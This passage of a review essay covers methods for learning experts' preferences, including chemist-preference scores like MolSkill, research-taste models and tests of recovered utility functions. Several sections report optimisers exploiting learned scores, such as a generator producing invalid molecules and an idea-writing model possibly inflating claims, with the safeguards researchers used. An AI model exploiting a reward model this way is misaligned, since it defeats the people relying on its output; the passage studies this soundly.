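*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models on 1,000 of these pairs as part of ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. The models received the same question as the chemists, with each molecule written as a line of text. Many models did no better than guessing. But on a sample of the other ChemBench questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered almost twice as many correctly as the best of the 19 chemists who took part.

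*A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that an AI research assistant scored 56% on the same preference questions, four points below the best model in the comparison. Guessing would rarely score above 53% on 1,000 questions, so the best models had some ability to predict the chemists' choices. Even the top score of 60% is below the roughly 68% implied by MolSkill's AUROC, but MolSkill, unlike the language models, had trained on thousands of the chemists' answers.

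One explanation is that the chemists' preferences reflect something beyond general chemical knowledge. Another is that the models had trouble working out a molecule's structure from a line of text, while the chemists looked at drawings. ChemBench offers some support for the second explanation. When asked how many signals a molecule would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which depends on its symmetry, o1-preview was right only 22% of the time. Mirza and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

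### What the score reflects

Choung and colleagues compared MolSkill's scores with many standard molecular measures, and no correlation exceeded 0.4. The highest was with QED, a widely used drug-likeness score that combines several calculated properties with a check for undesirable chemical groups. They concluded that MolSkill captures information that existing measures do not.

The low correlations are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. A score can be largely a combination of familiar measures without closely tracking any one of them. Ten unrelated measures that each had a correlation of 0.3 with the score could together account for 90% of its variation. This is a real possibility here because the network's inputs include calculated properties of this kind. An ordinary correlation also wouldn't reveal a preference for middling values, such as for molecules that are neither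 too greasy nor too soluble. Some of the variation these measures don't explain may also be error in the score, which wouldn't correlate with any measure.

The correlations also don't identify the chemists' criteria. Choung and colleagues looked for these criteria by cutting the training molecules into fragments and giving each fragment the average score of the molecules that contained it. Long carbon chains, thioureas and sugar-like structures scored poorly, while pyrimidines, sulfones and other common parts of drugs scored well. Most medicinal chemists would recognise these preferences. But the average mixes a fragment's own effect with the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. If a harmless ring tends to appear in molecules with long chains, its average will be worse because of the chains.

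Another test measured whether the score could distinguish drug-like molecules from artificial ones. The drug-like molecules were approved drugs and other ChEMBL compounds. The artificial ones came from GDB, a family of databases of possible structures enumerated by computer. MolSkill separated the two groups clearly, but QED did not.

Differences in molecular size explain part of this result. The artificial molecules have at most 17 atoms other than hydrogen, and most of the drug-like ones are much larger, so counting atoms would separate many of them. QED tends to give large molecules low scores, which put it at a disadvantage. When the researchers kept only the smaller drug-like molecules, QED could also separate the groups. For approved drugs of about 17 atoms, both scores did little better than chance. MolSkill did best on drug-like molecules with more than 30 atoms, which have no artificial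 counterparts of similar size. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether MolSkill would recognise a good molecule among others of the same size.

*Getting Inside the Mind of the Medicinal Chemist with Machine Learning* (2023), a post on the blog Practical Cheminformatics, describes an independent test of an early release of MolSkill on 1,935 marketed drugs and three sets of 2,000 other molecules, including one set of "odd" structures that most chemists would call impossible. MolSkill gave the drugs and the ordinary ChEMBL compounds better scores than the odd structures, but so did QED. The blogger said he would probably keep using QED because he understood how it worked, while MolSkill was "a bit of a black box".

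The developers replied that he should have filtered out problematic molecules first, since the network had never trained on any. When they reran the test with the filters on, MolSkill still separated the odd structures from the ordinary ones, while QED could not. This supports their claim that MolSkill adds something to QED, but also confirms that MolSkill's score is reliable only for molecules like those in its training data. A third score did particularly well at picking out the odd structures. It doesn't use chemists' opinions and mainly measures how common a molecule's fragments are in a large database.

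### When a program optimises the score

A program that searches for the best possible score will quickly leave the range of scores seen in the original data. Choung and colleagues had a program generate new molecules and search for ones that MolSkill scored well. The early results were encouraging, with reasonable mixtures of rings and carbon atoms and several groups typical of drugs. But the researchers found it useful to stop or restrain the search when scores reached a magnitude of about 9, close to the limit of what they had seen in their data. Without this restraint, the program produced odd or chemically invalid molecules.

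Choung and colleagues attribute this to the generator exploiting the score in regions outside the network's training data. The chemists had compared only real molecules, so the network was never trained to score impossible ones low. The chemists would presumably have rejected such molecules at once. Optimising the score therefore leads to molecules they would not choose, much as the novelty-only model of the reviewer failed when the next year's proposals were different. MolSkill achieves predictive recovery on ordinary molecules, but it does not contain whatever rule makes a chemist reject an impossible one.

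Novartis has used MolSkill on several projects to filter large sets of molecules without anyone looking at each one. Filtering is safer than open-ended optimisation if the molecules resemble those in the training data. Choung and colleagues do not report whether the molecules that passed the filter later did better in experiments.

### Learning while the program designs molecules

The researchers can also keep asking the chemist about the molecules that the generator produces. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a method before MolSkill. The chemist first names the properties that matter, gives each one a weight, and makes a rough guess at its acceptable range. She then marks individual molecules as good or not good, and the method adjusts the ranges to fit her answers.

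One version of the score multiplies the properties' desirabilities instead of adding them, so one bad property lowers the score much more. If two equally weighted properties have desirabilities of 1 and 0.1, the score is √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32, while an ordinary average would be 0.55. In simulations with a known goal, fewer than 200 answers brought a significant improvement. But the method assumes that the chemist's stated criteria and weights are correct, and that her standards don't change as she sees more molecules.

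In *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the weights as well. They wanted a model whose reasoning a chemist could read. Three experts rated 150 computer-generated molecules that might bind to a dopamine receptor, and the researchers turned each rating into a like or a dislike. They modelled each expert's chance of liking a molecule as a logistic function of a weighted sum of ten properties, such as molecular weight, greasiness and ease of synthesis. Their Bayesian method initially assumes that most weights are close to zero and gives a margin of uncertainty for each one.

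The fitted weights differed between the experts in ways that matched their own accounts:

| | What the expert reported | Properties with notable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Rejected molecules that looked odd | Undesirable substructures |
| Expert 2 | Wanted molecules that were stable, reasonably greasy and possible to make | Greasiness, then ease of synthesis |
| Expert 3 | Cared most about ease of synthesis | Ease of synthesis |

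All three also gave high weight to the predicted chance that a molecule would bind to the receptor. This finding is less revealing, because binding was the goal of the exercise and the screen showed the prediction beside each molecule.

Nahal and colleagues judged the models against the experts' own accounts, so they rated their Bayesian model above a random forest that predicted the likes and dislikes more accurately but also gave importance to molecular weight, which no expert had emphasised. This reasoning has the same weakness as Slovic's choice of a measure that agreed with his stockbrokers. If chemists' accounts are reliable enough to decide between models, a model adds little to them, and if they aren't, agreement with them is weak evidence for a model. The experts could have been basing some of their judgments on molecular weight without knowing it.

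The three experts were also co-authors of the paper, and the researchers fitted the models to all 150 molecules, holding none back for testing. They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression, which uses essentially the same formula but doesn't assume that most weights are near zero. Fitted to the same answers, the ordinary regression did not detect Expert 1's concern with undesirable substructures or Expert 3's with ease of synthesis. This suggests that 150 likes and dislikes are too few to determine ten weights, particularly since some of the properties were strongly correlated. The study improves on MolSkill by modelling each expert separately and giving weights that the experts can dispute, but it is only a small demonstration.

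### Choosing which molecules to test

Two more recent methods use comparisons to select molecules for resource-intensive calculations or experiments. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) developed CheapVS, in which a chemist compares pairs of molecules that trade one drug property against another. CheapVS uses these choices to guide its search through a large library of molecules. The published test was to find known drugs hidden in the library, so no new molecules were tested in a laboratory.

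*Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (Wijaya, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISMS, a method for combining comparisons from cheap, unreliable judges and expensive, better ones. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula but fixes the score of each molecule already measured in a laboratory at its measured value, which puts the other scores in the same units. Because the differences between measured molecules are known, the researchers can also estimate how noisy a judge is. From choices alone, they couldn't tell whether a judge was noisy or the molecules differed little.

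A cheap judge first compares all the eligible pairs. The method then sends the most useful pairs to a better judge, ranking them by

log(1 + c × p(1 − p) × V)

where p is the estimated chance that the first molecule is better, V is the uncertainty about the gap between the two, and c depends on how much weight the better judge's answers carry. MolSkill's selection rule used only the uncertainty about the gap, without the p(1 − p) term that favours close calls.

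Wijaya and colleagues tested PRISMS by replaying old experiments from 14 drug-discovery data sets. Each simulated campaign started with measurements of ten molecules and revealed ten more per round. PRISMS took an average of 11.1 rounds to find five of the ten best molecules, while a standard method that used only measurements took 19.3. Having a second judge mattered more than carefully choosing which pairs it compared. Removing the better judge lowered a measure of how quickly the best molecules turned up by 16.5%, while giving it random pairs lowered the measure by 7.7%.

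No chemist took part in these campaigns. The weaker judge was a combination of computer models, and the better judge was a program that looked up the true answer and reversed it 25% of the time. Wijaya and colleagues also tested errors that were more common in close pairs or that depended on a molecule's basic structure. A real chemist might be less accurate than any of these programs, or might make the same mistake about a whole family of molecules.

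PRISMS also differs from MolSkill in that its judges say which molecule has the higher value of a measurable property, so an experiment can prove them wrong. The Novartis chemists said which molecule they preferred, so their answers give no estimate of how often a chemist would be right about a measurement.

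## Models of researchers' judgment about which ideas to pursue

A laboratory can test a molecule soon after a chemist picks it, but it may take years to learn whether a research idea was worth pursuing, and if nobody pursues it, nobody finds out. Researchers therefore choose ideas before most of the evidence exists, and they seldom state their reasons as rules that someone else could apply. Reviewers work from written criteria but reach very different verdicts. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of 48 studies in which agreement between journal reviewers had a kappa of only 0.17.

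Research ideas are a hard test for preference-based learning because no measurement can show, at the time of the review, that a reviewer is wrong about an idea. A statistician can therefore check a model only against more opinions.

### Seven quantum researchers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, modelled seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms. They collected papers in the field and had a language model rewrite each one as a proposal, presenting its results as aims or hypotheses. A language model then scored every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. For novelty, a minor variation on a known method scores 1 and a new kind of formal object scores 3. Each researcher compared 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting and reported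 their confidence in each choice. Fan and colleagues fitted the model to 15 of each researcher's comparisons and kept the other 10 for testing.

Their utility function adds conditional rules to a weighted sum:

u = w₁s₁ + … + w₆s₆ + a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …

Each s is the proposal's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Each r records whether a rule applies to the proposal, and each a is the amount the rule adds or subtracts. A researcher might, for example, value generality only in proposals that also explain why a method works, which a rule can represent but a fixed weight cannot. The method accepts a personal rule only if it applies in at least five of the 15 comparisons, corrects at least one wrong prediction and makes no correct prediction wrong.

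Fifteen answers are too few to find six weights from scratch, so the method starts from a population model, meant to represent the preferences of the whole field, and adjusts it using the researcher's answers. Three language models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash), not people, supplied the preferences for the population model. They picked the better proposal in each training pair by majority vote, with the help of later citations and follow-up work.

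Fan and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the model picks the right proposal in both presentation orders. They also weight each test pair by 2 × (c − 0.5), where c is the researcher's confidence. A pair judged with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.8 and one judged with 60% confidence gets 0.2, so near-ties have little effect on the score.

A utility function makes the same choice whichever order the two options appear in, so one that assigned utilities at random would score about 0.5. A language model that answers from a prompt may choose differently when the order changes, and would score only about 0.25 if it chose at random each time. The low score in the first row of this table may therefore partly reflect inconsistency.

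| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the researcher's 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method, a small language model trained on comparisons | 0.642 |
| Population model, with no personal data | 0.680 |
| Population model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population model with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The researchers' own answers raised the score by 0.013, or about one more correct answer in 70. For the two researchers whose predictions Fan and colleagues list in full, the population model and the personal model disagreed on 9 of 20 test pairs. If they disagreed that often for everyone, chance would typically shift the difference between their scores by about 0.08 in a test of 70 pairs. Detecting a true difference of 0.013 would take about 10,000 pairs. The result is therefore compatible with a useful gain from personal data, no gain, or a loss.

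Results from simulated researchers are another reason to expect little from 15 answers. Fan and colleagues simulated 50 researchers and built their preferences directly from trade-offs between the criteria, so a weighted sum should fit them well. Yet fitting weights to each one raised the average score only from 0.592 to 0.606.

Personal data helped more when the starting point was worse. With a smaller language model, the population model scored 0.538 for the real researchers. The score was 0.648 after 13 comparisons, 0.599 after 14, and 0.613 after 15, so the size of the gain depends heavily on where one stops.

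### Two researchers who disagree

An average can hide important differences in individual taste. Two of the seven researchers, U04 and U05, compared the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five. For example, one preferred a proposal on optimal quantum simulation to a proposal on circuit-efficient randomised methods, and the other preferred the reverse.

Opposite choices can also come from noise. Suppose U04 and U05 had identical tastes but, like the Novartis chemists, matched their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time. They would then disagree on two of the ten pairs on average, and on five or more about 3% of the time. Noise would therefore be an unlikely explanation if these two researchers had been picked at random, but it is less unlikely here because Fan and colleagues chose them to illustrate disagreement, from the 21 possible pairings of seven researchers. Fan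 and colleagues did not repeat any pairs to measure each researcher's consistency.

Predictions for pairs on which two researchers disagreed are better evidence. The population model can't be right about both researchers on such a pair, because it gives everyone the same answer. The model with personal weights was right about both on one of the five pairs, and the model with personal weights and personal rules was right about both on three. A model that guessed at random for each researcher separately would be right about both on at least three pairs about one time in ten.

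The improvement was also uneven across researchers. Personal data raised the model's accuracy for U04 from four out of ten to eight and lowered it for U05 from seven to six, a net gain of three correct predictions. The net gain across all seven researchers was only about one, so the model probably lost about two across the other five, although weighting by confidence makes this figure approximate.

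Fan and colleagues also built a website that suggested proposals to 20 researchers in several fields. Some suggestions came from the personalised model and others from GPT-5.5, which had the researcher's full history in its prompt. When the two methods suggested different proposals and the researcher showed more interest in one, that proposal came from the personalised model 68% of the time. This supports using an explicit preference model rather than a prompt. It doesn't show that the personal part of the model was responsible, because the researchers never saw rankings from the population model alone.

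### Two thousand ratings from each person

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected much more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Language models had written the ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. Three other language models rated the same ideas in more detail. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model, a neural network that scores any idea, for each of the five raters on 320 of the requests.

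They used the other 80 requests to test whether each reward model put two ideas for the same request in the rater's order. They left out pairs that the rater had scored equally, which removed many of the hardest comparisons. This table gives the results for the two human raters:

| Reward model trained on the ratings of | Correct for PhD 1 | Correct for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 77% | 80% |
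| The other researcher | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 46% |

A model of either researcher predicted the other fairly well, so most of what the models learned was common to both. Learning what was specific to each researcher improved prediction by 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 points for PhD 2. Gu and colleagues give no margin of error for these improvements, but the margins for similar comparisons between language models were about three points either way. The improvement for PhD 2 is therefore probably real, while the one for PhD 1 may be due to chance.

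The language models' ratings were a poor substitute for a person's. This casts some doubt on Fan and colleagues' method, which takes its population preferences from a panel of language models, though their panel had information about how each idea turned out. Part of the gap in the table may come from the set-up, because the reward models of language models received a literature review with each idea and those of the human raters did not.

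### Writing ideas to suit a researcher

Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a small language model to write new research ideas. The generator that optimized the MolSkill score produced chemically invalid molecules, and a language model trained to write ideas might similarly exploit its score, for instance by making grand claims or describing experiments as if someone had already done them.

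The researchers added two safeguards. A language model rewrites each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scores it, so persuasive writing should not raise the score. A quality judge, also a language model, deducts up to one point for each of five faults: inventing gaps or misrepresenting earlier work, repeating earlier work, being impractical, having little value even if successful, and being incoherent. Ideas can also lose up to two points for excessive length and two for the wrong format.

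To test each part, Gu and colleagues removed it and asked GPT-5.6 Terra, whose preferences the generator was meant to satisfy, to compare the results with those of the full system:

| Part removed | Terra preferred the full system |
|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 of 76 |
| Reward model of Terra's preferences | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

Without the reward model, the generator had no information specific to Terra but still won a third of its comparisons with the full system. Without the quality judge, it optimised for Terra's learned preferences with almost no other constraint and won only 9%. This is strong evidence that the reward model was not safe to optimise by itself, even though it had correctly predicted Terra's ordering of existing ideas 77% of the time.

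The safeguard also makes the system less suited to recovering one person's utility function, because the quality judge applies the same standards to everyone. The system would show few impractical ideas even to a researcher who enjoys them.

The two PhD researchers compared ideas written for them with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. PhD 1 preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give results at least that high 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. The language models also compared ideas written for them with ideas written for each other, and preferred their own at least 19 times out of 30 in every match. The human researchers did not make that comparison, so it is unknown whether PhD 1 would prefer ideas tailored to PhD 1 over ideas tailored to PhD 2.

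### Looking for judgments that experts share

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, looked instead for cases in which experts agree. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one of the other three.

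Baig and colleagues used these scores to select 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after the discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

Other researchers agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated this by drawing a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two scores in a pair could come from different people, one of whom might be a harsher marker, so the estimate may be slightly low. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

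Of the language models available in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, give or take about ten points. Every other model was within the range that guessing could produce. None of these models had trained on the researchers' choices. They received only the proposals and instructions, so the 60% measures how well a general-purpose model can predict expert opinion. A model fitted to these ten people might do clearly better, as MolSkill did on the chemists' choices.

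In a side experiment, Baig and colleagues added some of the researchers' other judgments to the prompt. This improved some models and made others worse. Judging by their explanations, the models often seemed to rely on crude shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The models seem to have used different criteria from the researchers. Baig and colleagues had language models rate which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel, then compared the ratings with the models' and the researchers' choices. Fable 5's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with its own ratings of importance and 0.12 with its ratings of novelty. For the researchers' choices, the correlations with the same ratings were 0.23 and 0.36. The researchers may have cared more about novelty than about importance, or they may have given importance a large weight but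 disagreed with Fable 5 about which projects were important. This comparison cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The selection of pairs also limits what the 77% means. Baig and colleagues wanted a test with defensible answers, so they kept only preferences that one researcher held firmly and by a wide margin. The test is a good measure of shared judgment but a poor one of individual taste, because when two experts hold opposite preferences equally firmly, one of them is marked wrong.

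### Does discussion reveal preferences or change them?

Before filtering, the researchers hardly agreed at all. This table shows how often a researcher's preference between two answers to the same question matched the preferences of the two people outside the discussion:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |
| Judgments with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

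Discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but across all judgments, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Discussion may have taught the researchers which of their opinions deserved strong confidence. The effect is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, 30 of them based on one researcher's judgments, and chance could easily produce the nine-point difference between the two figures in the bottom row.

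If the increase is real, its cause matters. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about earlier work. Correcting such a mistake reveals the preference the researcher would have had if she had known the facts. In another 23%, the two researchers expected different results, for instance because one thought a technique would work more widely, so settling the disagreement would change a belief rather than a value.

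In 21% of cases, the researchers disagreed about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A researcher who gives way in such a disagreement has changed her weights, or at least the weights she is prepared to defend. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a simple study of whether jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, which she considered a sensible first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They did not reach agreement, but she then gave both proposals a 3 while still ranking the jailbreak study first. She might have seen some merit in his argument or just been polite.

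Politeness cannot explain all of the increase, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement with people who had not been in the room. The increase also does not seem to come from averaging out two people's errors. When they averaged the partners' scores from before the discussion, agreement with the people outside the room was 57%, no better than the 59% for one confident researcher alone. Better information and persuasion by arguments that would occur to any two researchers both remain possible explanations.

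The later judgments are probably better data for recovering what a researcher would endorse on reflection, at least where the discussion corrected a misreading. A model of how she chooses when working alone should use the earlier ones. The researchers revised their scores right after talking, so we can't tell from the data whether their new opinions lasted.

### Learning from a field's decisions

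Gong and colleagues trained models on where papers were published rather than on individual preferences. They argue that taste in research is partly collective, in that a field sorts its work fairly consistently over many years even though no single reviewer can state the standard or apply it reliably.

For management research, they divided 19 journals into four tiers of prestige. They reduced each paper to a short pitch that gave the research question and the theory behind it but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. After training on 4,479 pitches with known tiers, the models had to place 120 new ones. Gong and colleagues gave the same task to 48 journal editors and editorial board members and to 174 junior researchers:

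| | Pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 general-purpose language models with written criteria | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of experts | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on publication records | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out tied pitches, so the experts' figure covers only 89 of the 120. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings. But the junior researchers supplied about 21 per pitch and did no better, so a larger panel of experts might not have closed the gap.

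Asking for exact tiers exaggerates the difference between the trained model and everyone else. The experts agreed moderately on which pitches were better than others but drew the boundaries between tiers in different places, so their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047. Language models also had trouble with the boundaries. When Gong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two pitches from different tiers and asked which was better, it was right 76% of the time without special training and 84% after training on publication records. The experts did not take this version of the test, and they might have done much better on it than they did at assigning tiers.

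An answer here also counts as right when it matches the tier of the journal that published the paper. An editor who puts a pitch in the second tier when the paper appeared in the first may have misjudged the field, or may think the journal chose poorly. Where a paper appears depends on where the authors sent it, the quality of the study, what it found, and what several reviewers and editors thought. The model learns which kinds of question tend to end up in which journals, and no single expert made the decision it predicts.

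A journal can follow a rule that none of its reviewers uses. Suppose one reviewer judges papers only by novelty, a second only by rigor and a third only by usefulness, and the journal accepts any paper that at least two of them approve. It then accepts any paper with at least two of the three qualities. A model trained on its decisions would correctly give the qualities equal weight, so it would recover the journal's selection rule but not any reviewer's utility function.

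The selection rule also changes over time. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the new pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent papers. The older-data model put too many pitches in the top tier, probably because competition for the best journals had increased, though it also had about a quarter less training data.

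### Citations and experimental results

Citations offer a much larger record. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues assembled 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date, and trained language models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It had learned something broader than citation counts, because it also correctly predicted which of two conference submissions had received better review scores in 88.5% of pairs.

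Tong and colleagues defend this target with the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citations are an imperfect version of such a verdict. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first, and that matching papers by field and date cannot remove every bias. Abstracts also usually report findings, which a reviewer of proposals cannot know.

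Fan and colleagues tried a smaller model from this project as the starting point for their seven quantum researchers. After the same 15 comparisons from each person, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.693 for their own population model. With 70 test pairs, that difference is also too small to show which starting point is better. In principle, though, a model of the field will fail most often with researchers who deliberately look for ideas that others neglect, because their choices differ from the field's.

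Another target is the result of the research itself. Baig and colleagues cite *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, as an example of work that uses experimental results. An experiment can prove a prediction wrong, which opinions and citations cannot do. But two researchers could accept the same forecasts for two ideas and still choose differently, if one wants a dependable result and the other would rather risk failure for a chance at a major discovery.

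## How to check a recovered model

No single test can confirm that a model has recovered the reviewer's utility function. Accuracy on new choices tests predictive recovery, but a model with the wrong weights can still predict accurately. Testing structural recovery requires specially designed questions, and testing reflective recovery requires showing the reviewer the model and asking whether she stands by it.

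### The ceiling on accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the share of choices the model predicts correctly among those not used to fit it. A score of 75% is hard to interpret by itself, because even a perfect model can't predict the reviewer's slips. The statistician can estimate the highest possible score from how often the reviewer gives the same answer when shown the same pair again.

Suppose that on every pair she gives her usual answer with probability p, and that her errors on different occasions are independent. Her two answers match if she gives her usual answer both times or departs from it both times. Her retest agreement, a, is therefore

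a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

A perfect model always predicts the expert's usual answer, so it is right whenever she gives that answer, which happens with probability p. If she repeats 80% of her answers on a retest, the highest accuracy a model can reach is about 89%. If she repeats 70%, it is about 82%. These limits are higher than her retest agreement because a slip in either of her two answers can spoil a match, while the model's prediction is compared with only one answer.

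Experts make more errors on close pairs, which lowers the ceiling on how often a model can match their answers. Suppose an expert always gives the same answer on 60% of pairs and answers the other 40% at random. She again repeats 80% of her answers, but a perfect model would now match only 80% of them. So if an expert repeats 80% of her answers, the ceiling could be anywhere from 80% to 89%. Showing her some pairs many times would narrow the range. If she remembers her first answers, the estimated ceiling will be too high.

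How often different people agree limits the accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same answer. The Novartis chemists agreed with each other on roughly 68% of pairs, so the highest accuracy a model like MolSkill could reach was somewhere between 68% and 80%. MolSkill's accuracy was about 68%, so it may have learned nearly everything the chemists had in common or missed a good deal of it.

Low retest agreement can also mean that people had no preference to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined data that developers collect to train language models. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Removing them should have changed far fewer verdicts if they had shared everyone else's views and only made more mistakes. Discarding inconsistent answers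 can therefore change whose preferences a model represents, as well as how noisy the data are.

### Flaws that inflate the score

A model can score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined their own trial set of 250 pairs of images, brand designs, book material and technical designs, which three experts had judged. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would get that score. A program that looked only for a telltale word in the filenames would score 91.2%.

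Randomising the positions fixed the first problem. But five AI models still got every pair right in three of the four categories, so those pairs were too easy to show which model was best.

A statistician can guard against such flaws by comparing the model with trivial rules, such as always picking the longer proposal. Another check is to hold back whole proposals for testing, instead of single comparisons. If a proposal wins ten comparisons in the fitting data, a flexible model can predict an eleventh win from those ten alone, without having learned anything about the reviewer's criteria.

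### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine a model's accuracy and its ceiling in one number:

completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − lowest possible error)

A random guess between two proposals is wrong 50% of the time. If the model is wrong 25% of the time and the lowest possible error is 11%, its completeness is (50 − 25)/(50 − 11), or 64%.

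Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the lowest possible error with a lookup table, which records the best single prediction for every combination of features in the data and assumes nothing about how the features combine. In one test, people stated how much various lotteries were worth to them. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading economic model, was 95% complete, even though its mean squared error was 67. Most of that error arose because the same lottery was given different values, which no rule based only on the lottery could predict. In another test, people tried to produce random sequences, and the best model of their mistakes was only 24% complete.

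A lookup table needs many answers for each combination of features, more than most experts will give. But the same idea can help detect missing criteria. Suppose the reviewer repeats 80% of her answers when she sees the same two proposals again. The statistician replaces them with different proposals that have the same novelty and feasibility scores, and the reviewer's answers match only 65% of the time. If errors are equally likely on every pair, a model that uses only those scores can predict at most about 77% of her answers, not the 89% implied by her 80% repeat rate. A model that reached 77% would be 100% complete for those features, even though she must be responding to something that the scores leave out or measure badly.

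Completeness also depends on which pairs are in the data, and a model may be complete only because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that measuring restrictiveness means fitting the model to artificial data sets and seeing how well it approximates them. In the reviewer's case, the statistician could generate answers from many random rules in which more novelty and more feasibility are always better. If a weighted sum fits those answers as well as it fits the reviewer's, its good fit is no evidence that she uses a weighted sum.

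### Simulated experts

Before trusting a set of inferred weights, the statistician needs to know whether the method would find the right weights if they existed. One way is to simulate reviewers with known weights, have them answer the same pairs as the real reviewer with about the same amount of noise, and fit the model to their answers. Kutchukian and colleagues ran a check of this kind on their models of chemists.

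Suppose the real reviewer has answered only 20 pairs like J (novelty 8, feasibility 2) and K (novelty 5, feasibility 6). For simulated reviewers with a true w of 0.6, 95% of estimates would fall between about 0.47 and 0.73, even if the statistician knew how steady the reviewers were. So 20 answers are too few to establish that she cares more about novelty than feasibility.

Some of the simulated reviewers should break the model's assumptions, for example by rejecting every proposal that scores below 4 on feasibility, so that the statistician can see whether the fit would reveal the broken assumption. Even if the method passes, the real reviewer may be unlike any of the simulated ones.

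### Pairs on which rival models disagree

The pairs must also separate criteria that are usually correlated. For example, the statistician could expose the novelty-only model by inventing pairs of proposals with the same novelty but different feasibility.

Some invented options combine features in absurd ways. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a study of how a food charity should allocate donations, left out neighbourhoods with both very high incomes and very high poverty. This kept the questions believable but made it harder to tell whether a person cared about income or poverty.

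The next step is to fit models of other forms to the same answers. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, and found that a weighted sum predicted best. This result supports the weighted sum less than it seems to, because each person had answered at most about 150 questions, and flexible models usually need more data than that to outperform a simple one, even when the simple one is wrong.

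New questions are more informative if the rival models predict different answers. Suppose one model is a weighted sum with w = 0.6, and the other requires a feasibility of at least 4 and then ranks options by novelty.

| First proposal (n, f) | Second proposal (n, f) | Weighted sum predicts | Threshold rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 7 | 5, 5 | First (93%) | First |
| 9, 3 | 5, 5 | First (83%) | Second |
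| 6, 4 | 5, 10 | Second (86%) | First |

The first pair is nearly useless for deciding between the weighted sum and the threshold rule, but three pairs like the second may be enough. The probability that the reviewer picks the second proposal all three times is about 0.5% under the weighted sum and 73% under the threshold rule with errors on 10% of pairs.

This evidence counts against the weighted sum, but it favors the threshold rule only over the other models the statistician considered. No pair can distinguish between models that always predict the same choice, like the two rules for the London bail decisions.

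### Distances between utility functions

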